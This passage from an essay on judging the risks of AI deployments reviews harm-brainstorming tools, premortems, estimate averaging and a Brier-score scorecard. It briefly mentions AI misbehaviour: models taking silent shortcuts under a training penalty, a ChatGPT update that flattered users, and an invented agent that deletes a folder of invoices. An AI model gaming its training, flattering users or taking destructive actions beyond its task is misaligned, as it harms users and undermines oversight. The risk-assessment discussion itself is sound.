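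However, people who reason this way can predict that silent shortcuts will increase, but not by how much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) notes that qualitative arguments still dominate discussion of how training changes a model's traits, and proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Without measurements, someone who correctly foresaw the effect of Google's penalty could not have said whether the silent share would end up at 12% or 90%.

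## What makes judgments of danger better

Several tools are meant to help people who build or review AI systems notice what could go wrong. Researchers usually test such a tool by counting how many harms people list after using it. That count doesn't measure how accurately people judge danger, because a reviewer could list ten possible harms for every proposal and still not know which proposal to check first.

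The reviewer in the earlier example flagged 100 of 1,000 uses and missed eight harmful ones among the other 900. Suppose a tool leads the reviewer to flag another 100. Picking those at random from the 900 would catch about one more harmful use (100 × 8/900). If the tool doesn't help the reviewer do clearly better than that, it has only made them more cautious.

### Failures of imagination

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) suggest that when AI developers miss harms, the cause is often a "failure of imagination", the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's term for forecasts that leave out much of what the future will contain. They read 35 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had begun asking researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. Some researchers considered only war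 or mass disaster, and others counted only obstacles to using the technology as harms. One paper said of a possible failure that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

These researchers were describing their own papers, and some treated the statement as a sales pitch, so they may have left out harms they had imagined. Imagining harms also doesn't help with risks that people have already thought of. For example, OpenAI had described emotional reliance on ChatGPT months before it released the update that flattered users.

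Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that checklists solve the problem, because checklists tend to be too general and may even narrow the range of harms people consider. More recent tools show people specific cases instead.

### Learning from past incidents

Farsight is a tool that works alongside software for writing instructions for an AI model. It shows news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people they might affect and how. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on 42 Google employees. Participants first had ten minutes to list the possible harms of an email summariser on their own. They then studied a different system using either Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they had ten minutes to list the possible harms of an article summariser, again on their own.

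| Aid | Average change in harms listed unaided | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 | 1.21 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 | 1.27 |
| Written guide | −0.14 | – |

By convention, a d of 0.8 is already large. The people with the written guide had just as much practice, so practice alone can't explain the gains. At first, most participants looked for harms by starting from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more started from who would use the system and how, and more considered people who would never use it. This change is promising because most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed someone who hadn't used the system.

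Seven researchers then rated how likely and how severe the harms were, without knowing which aid each participant had used. The average ratings of the harms that participants listed unaided did not change significantly. This is only weak evidence that the longer lists weren't padded with far-fetched harms, because the raters barely agreed with one another (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). When one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real change in quality, and nobody compared them with what happened later.

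Some practitioners may need a reason to care about possible harms before they need help thinking of them. At a company studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one developer said she would fill in the risk assessment only if she had to, and another team filled it in afterwards to satisfy clients. The researchers therefore had a language model write short, surprising stories about harm from the practitioner's own kind of product. In one, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories named five times as many new categories of harm as those who read ordinary ones. Nahar and colleagues note that earlier tools may have looked better than they were because people who volunteer to test them tend to care about the subject already.

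However, the stories are invented, and the system selects severe and surprising ones. They can show a reviewer that a harm is possible, but not how often it happens. A reviewer who vividly remembers the lift story may overestimate how common that kind of failure is.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) finds past incidents that matter for a new product. Its dataset covers 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products, and GPT-4o labelled each one on eight features, such as the type of technology and who uses it. A formula scores an incident's relevance to a product by adding weighted points for matching features and similar wording. For an email marketing tool, it found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, whereas a method that compared only wording found one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

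GPT-4o, the judge, picked the formula's choice in 212 of 246 such comparisons, or 86.2%. But GPT-4o had also produced the relevance ratings used to train the formula, so the formula may partly have been fitted to that model's biases. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is some reassurance that the matches are relevant, but it doesn't show that products matched with serious incidents later cause similar harm.

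Tang and colleagues also had 21 students and researchers draw up a risk assessment plan, use RiskLens and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including confidence. One said the incident reports "made my decision feel more defensible". The study had no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so the participants may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

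People who browse an incident database can also pick up its biases. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a university class that spent 80 minutes exploring the database and looking for incidents to add. The 30 students who completed surveys before and after came, as a group, to see safety and accountability as more urgent, and fairness, privacy and transparency as less so. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the large number of reports about self-driving cars and similar failures caused the shift. Fraud and scams are now prominent in the database, so a class that did the same exercise today might come away with different priorities. The study had no control group and didn't test whether students could predict harm.

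### Repeats and new mechanisms

Learning from incidents makes most sense when the same failures recur. In an example from Feffer and colleagues, Google software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta software labelled Black men as primates in 2021. Someone at Meta who knew about the Google case would have known to test for the same kind of error.

An incident can also be useful for judging a product in another field if the failure could happen in the same way. RiskLens matched a digital wallet with a chatbot service whose users could see other people's private conversations. The comparison is sensible because the wallet also stores private information.

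Danger is hardest to judge when a familiar use can fail in a new way. Suppose someone in 2024 wanted an agent to tidy a project folder and searched for incidents involving file organisation. They would mostly have found problems with ordinary software, which doesn't decide for itself to delete files, so the search could have made the agent seem safer than it was. Products that RiskLens classed as autonomous agents made up 1.0% of its first collection, which ended in October 2024, and 18.0% of the products added later. A tool that depends on past incidents will be least informative just after such a change, when reviewers most need help.

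### Imagining that the project has failed

A team can run a premortem without finding a similar past case. In the version Klein describes in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, and the team reads the reasons out one at a time and looks for ways to improve the plan. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. In one session, someone who had kept quiet throughout a long earlier meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field.

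Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Collins points out in *The premortem* that in the 1989 study Klein was citing, people came up with about 30% more reasons, and the quality of those reasons wasn't assessed. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health care paper from 2026, still describes the 30% as a gain in accuracy.

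An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes, provides better evidence. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges who didn't know which method each team had used found more risks that were both creative and plausible on the premortem teams' lists. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming the serious problems that the original planners had missed.

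Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing accuracy, because the researchers compared the lists with what had happened. But it covered one project and only about 20 teams, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three tests of the quality of the teams' work.

Premortems also make people less sure of a plan. In a study of 178 students assessing a lockdown plan for swine flu, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That helps only if people were overconfident. Gandhi (2021), reporting on four studies of predictions and personal goals, urges caution because such methods can have side effects. Asking an AI model to do a premortem may not help. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a prompt that included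 one did not significantly change the accuracy of AI forecasts.

### Separate ratings, then an average

Averaging several people's estimates has a mathematical advantage. If one reviewer puts the chance of harm at 2% and another at 20%, their average is 11%.

| | Mean of the two reviewers' Brier scores | Brier score of their average |
|---|---|---|
| Harm happens | 0.8002 | 0.7921 |
| No harm happens | 0.0202 | 0.0121 |

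Lower scores are better, and the averaged estimate's score is 0.0081 lower than the mean of the two reviewers' scores, whatever happens. This gain is always the square of half the gap between the two estimates. One of the reviewers may still score better than the averaged estimate, but the company doesn't know in advance which one. The advantage of averaging can be large, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament it was about one standard deviation.

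Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. If n reviewers have errors of typical size s, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, the typical error of their average is

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r),

assuming that none of them is consistently too high or too low. With four reviewers and unrelated errors, averaging halves the typical error. With a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the error by only 21%. If a senior colleague speaks first and the others adjust their estimates, the correlation rises and much of the benefit disappears. Reviewers should therefore write down their estimates before they discuss a case. Even then, averaging can't correct a mistake that they all share, such as not knowing that an agent can delete backups.

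### Simple formulas

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about patients with those of simple statistical rules, and found that the rules usually did at least as well. Such a rule adds up a few facts about a case, each with a fixed weight, so unlike a tired reviewer, it always gives the same result for the same facts. A rule for AI uses might add a point if the system can delete or send things, another if nobody checks its actions as it works, and another if it affects people who didn't choose to use it.

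The nearest AI example is the four-signal formula, which predicted failures better than leading AI models that read the training data directly. The two hospital teams also used a formula, but they still disagreed widely because the scores they multiplied were themselves impressions. Breaking a judgment into parts doesn't always help either, as the decision tree for the AI Act showed on non-obvious systems. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) says only that splitting a complex task into parts may improve experts' estimates.

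Choosing good weights also requires a record of which uses caused harm, and few companies keep one.

### A scorecard

A company can start such a record with a spreadsheet. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, provides some evidence that practice with probabilities can help. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

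Before each approved use goes live, every reviewer writes down the chance of an incident within six months and the most likely reason for one. The team averages the probabilities and agrees on a main reason. It also decides in advance what will count as an incident, including near misses. Two invented entries show why it should record both:

| Approved use | Chance | Main reason | After six months |
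|---|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts customer complaints | 30% | It may rank an urgent complaint too low | A complaint about a gas leak waited nine days |
| Agent that files invoices | 2% | It may misread an amount | It deleted a folder of unpaid invoices |

The team understood how the first system could fail, but with the invoice agent it was worried about the wrong thing. Readers could not have seen that mistake from the probability alone.

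Now suppose the team approves 100 uses and checks them all after six months:

| Stated chance | Uses | Incidents expected | Incidents found | Incidents matching the recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 12 | 7 |

The team's Brier score is 0.1036. Giving every use the actual incident rate of 12% would have scored 0.1056, so the team did slightly better than someone who knew the overall rate but couldn't tell the uses apart. Its main problem is that it seems to have underestimated the risk of the uses it thought were safest. If their true risk had been 2%, four or more incidents among them would have had only about a 2% chance of happening, assuming the incidents were independent.

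The recorded reasons can help the team decide what to change. In one of those four cases, the team had named the right danger but underestimated it, so it should consider raising its estimates for similar risks. In the other three, it hadn't recorded the danger at all. If all three involved agents changing files, the team should start asking what each agent can change. Individual reviewers' notes may show that someone had seen the danger but the others talked them out of it.

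Someone who hasn't seen the estimates should decide whether an incident occurred and whether it matched the reason given, because people easily persuade themselves that they saw a problem coming. The team also has to check logs and ask the people affected about incidents, since otherwise it will mistake a lack of complaints for good judgment. If the supplier changes the model during the six months, the team should start a new entry.

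The scorecard can't show whether the team was right to reject other uses, and six months is too short to detect slow harms or rare disasters. A company could learn a little more by running some rejected uses on a copy of its data, where mistakes can be undone.

A company could use the same records to test the tools, by holding a premortem for a randomly chosen half of its proposals and comparing the Brier scores of the two halves. If incidents were as common as in this example, reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take thousands of uses in each half, so companies would probably have to pool their results.
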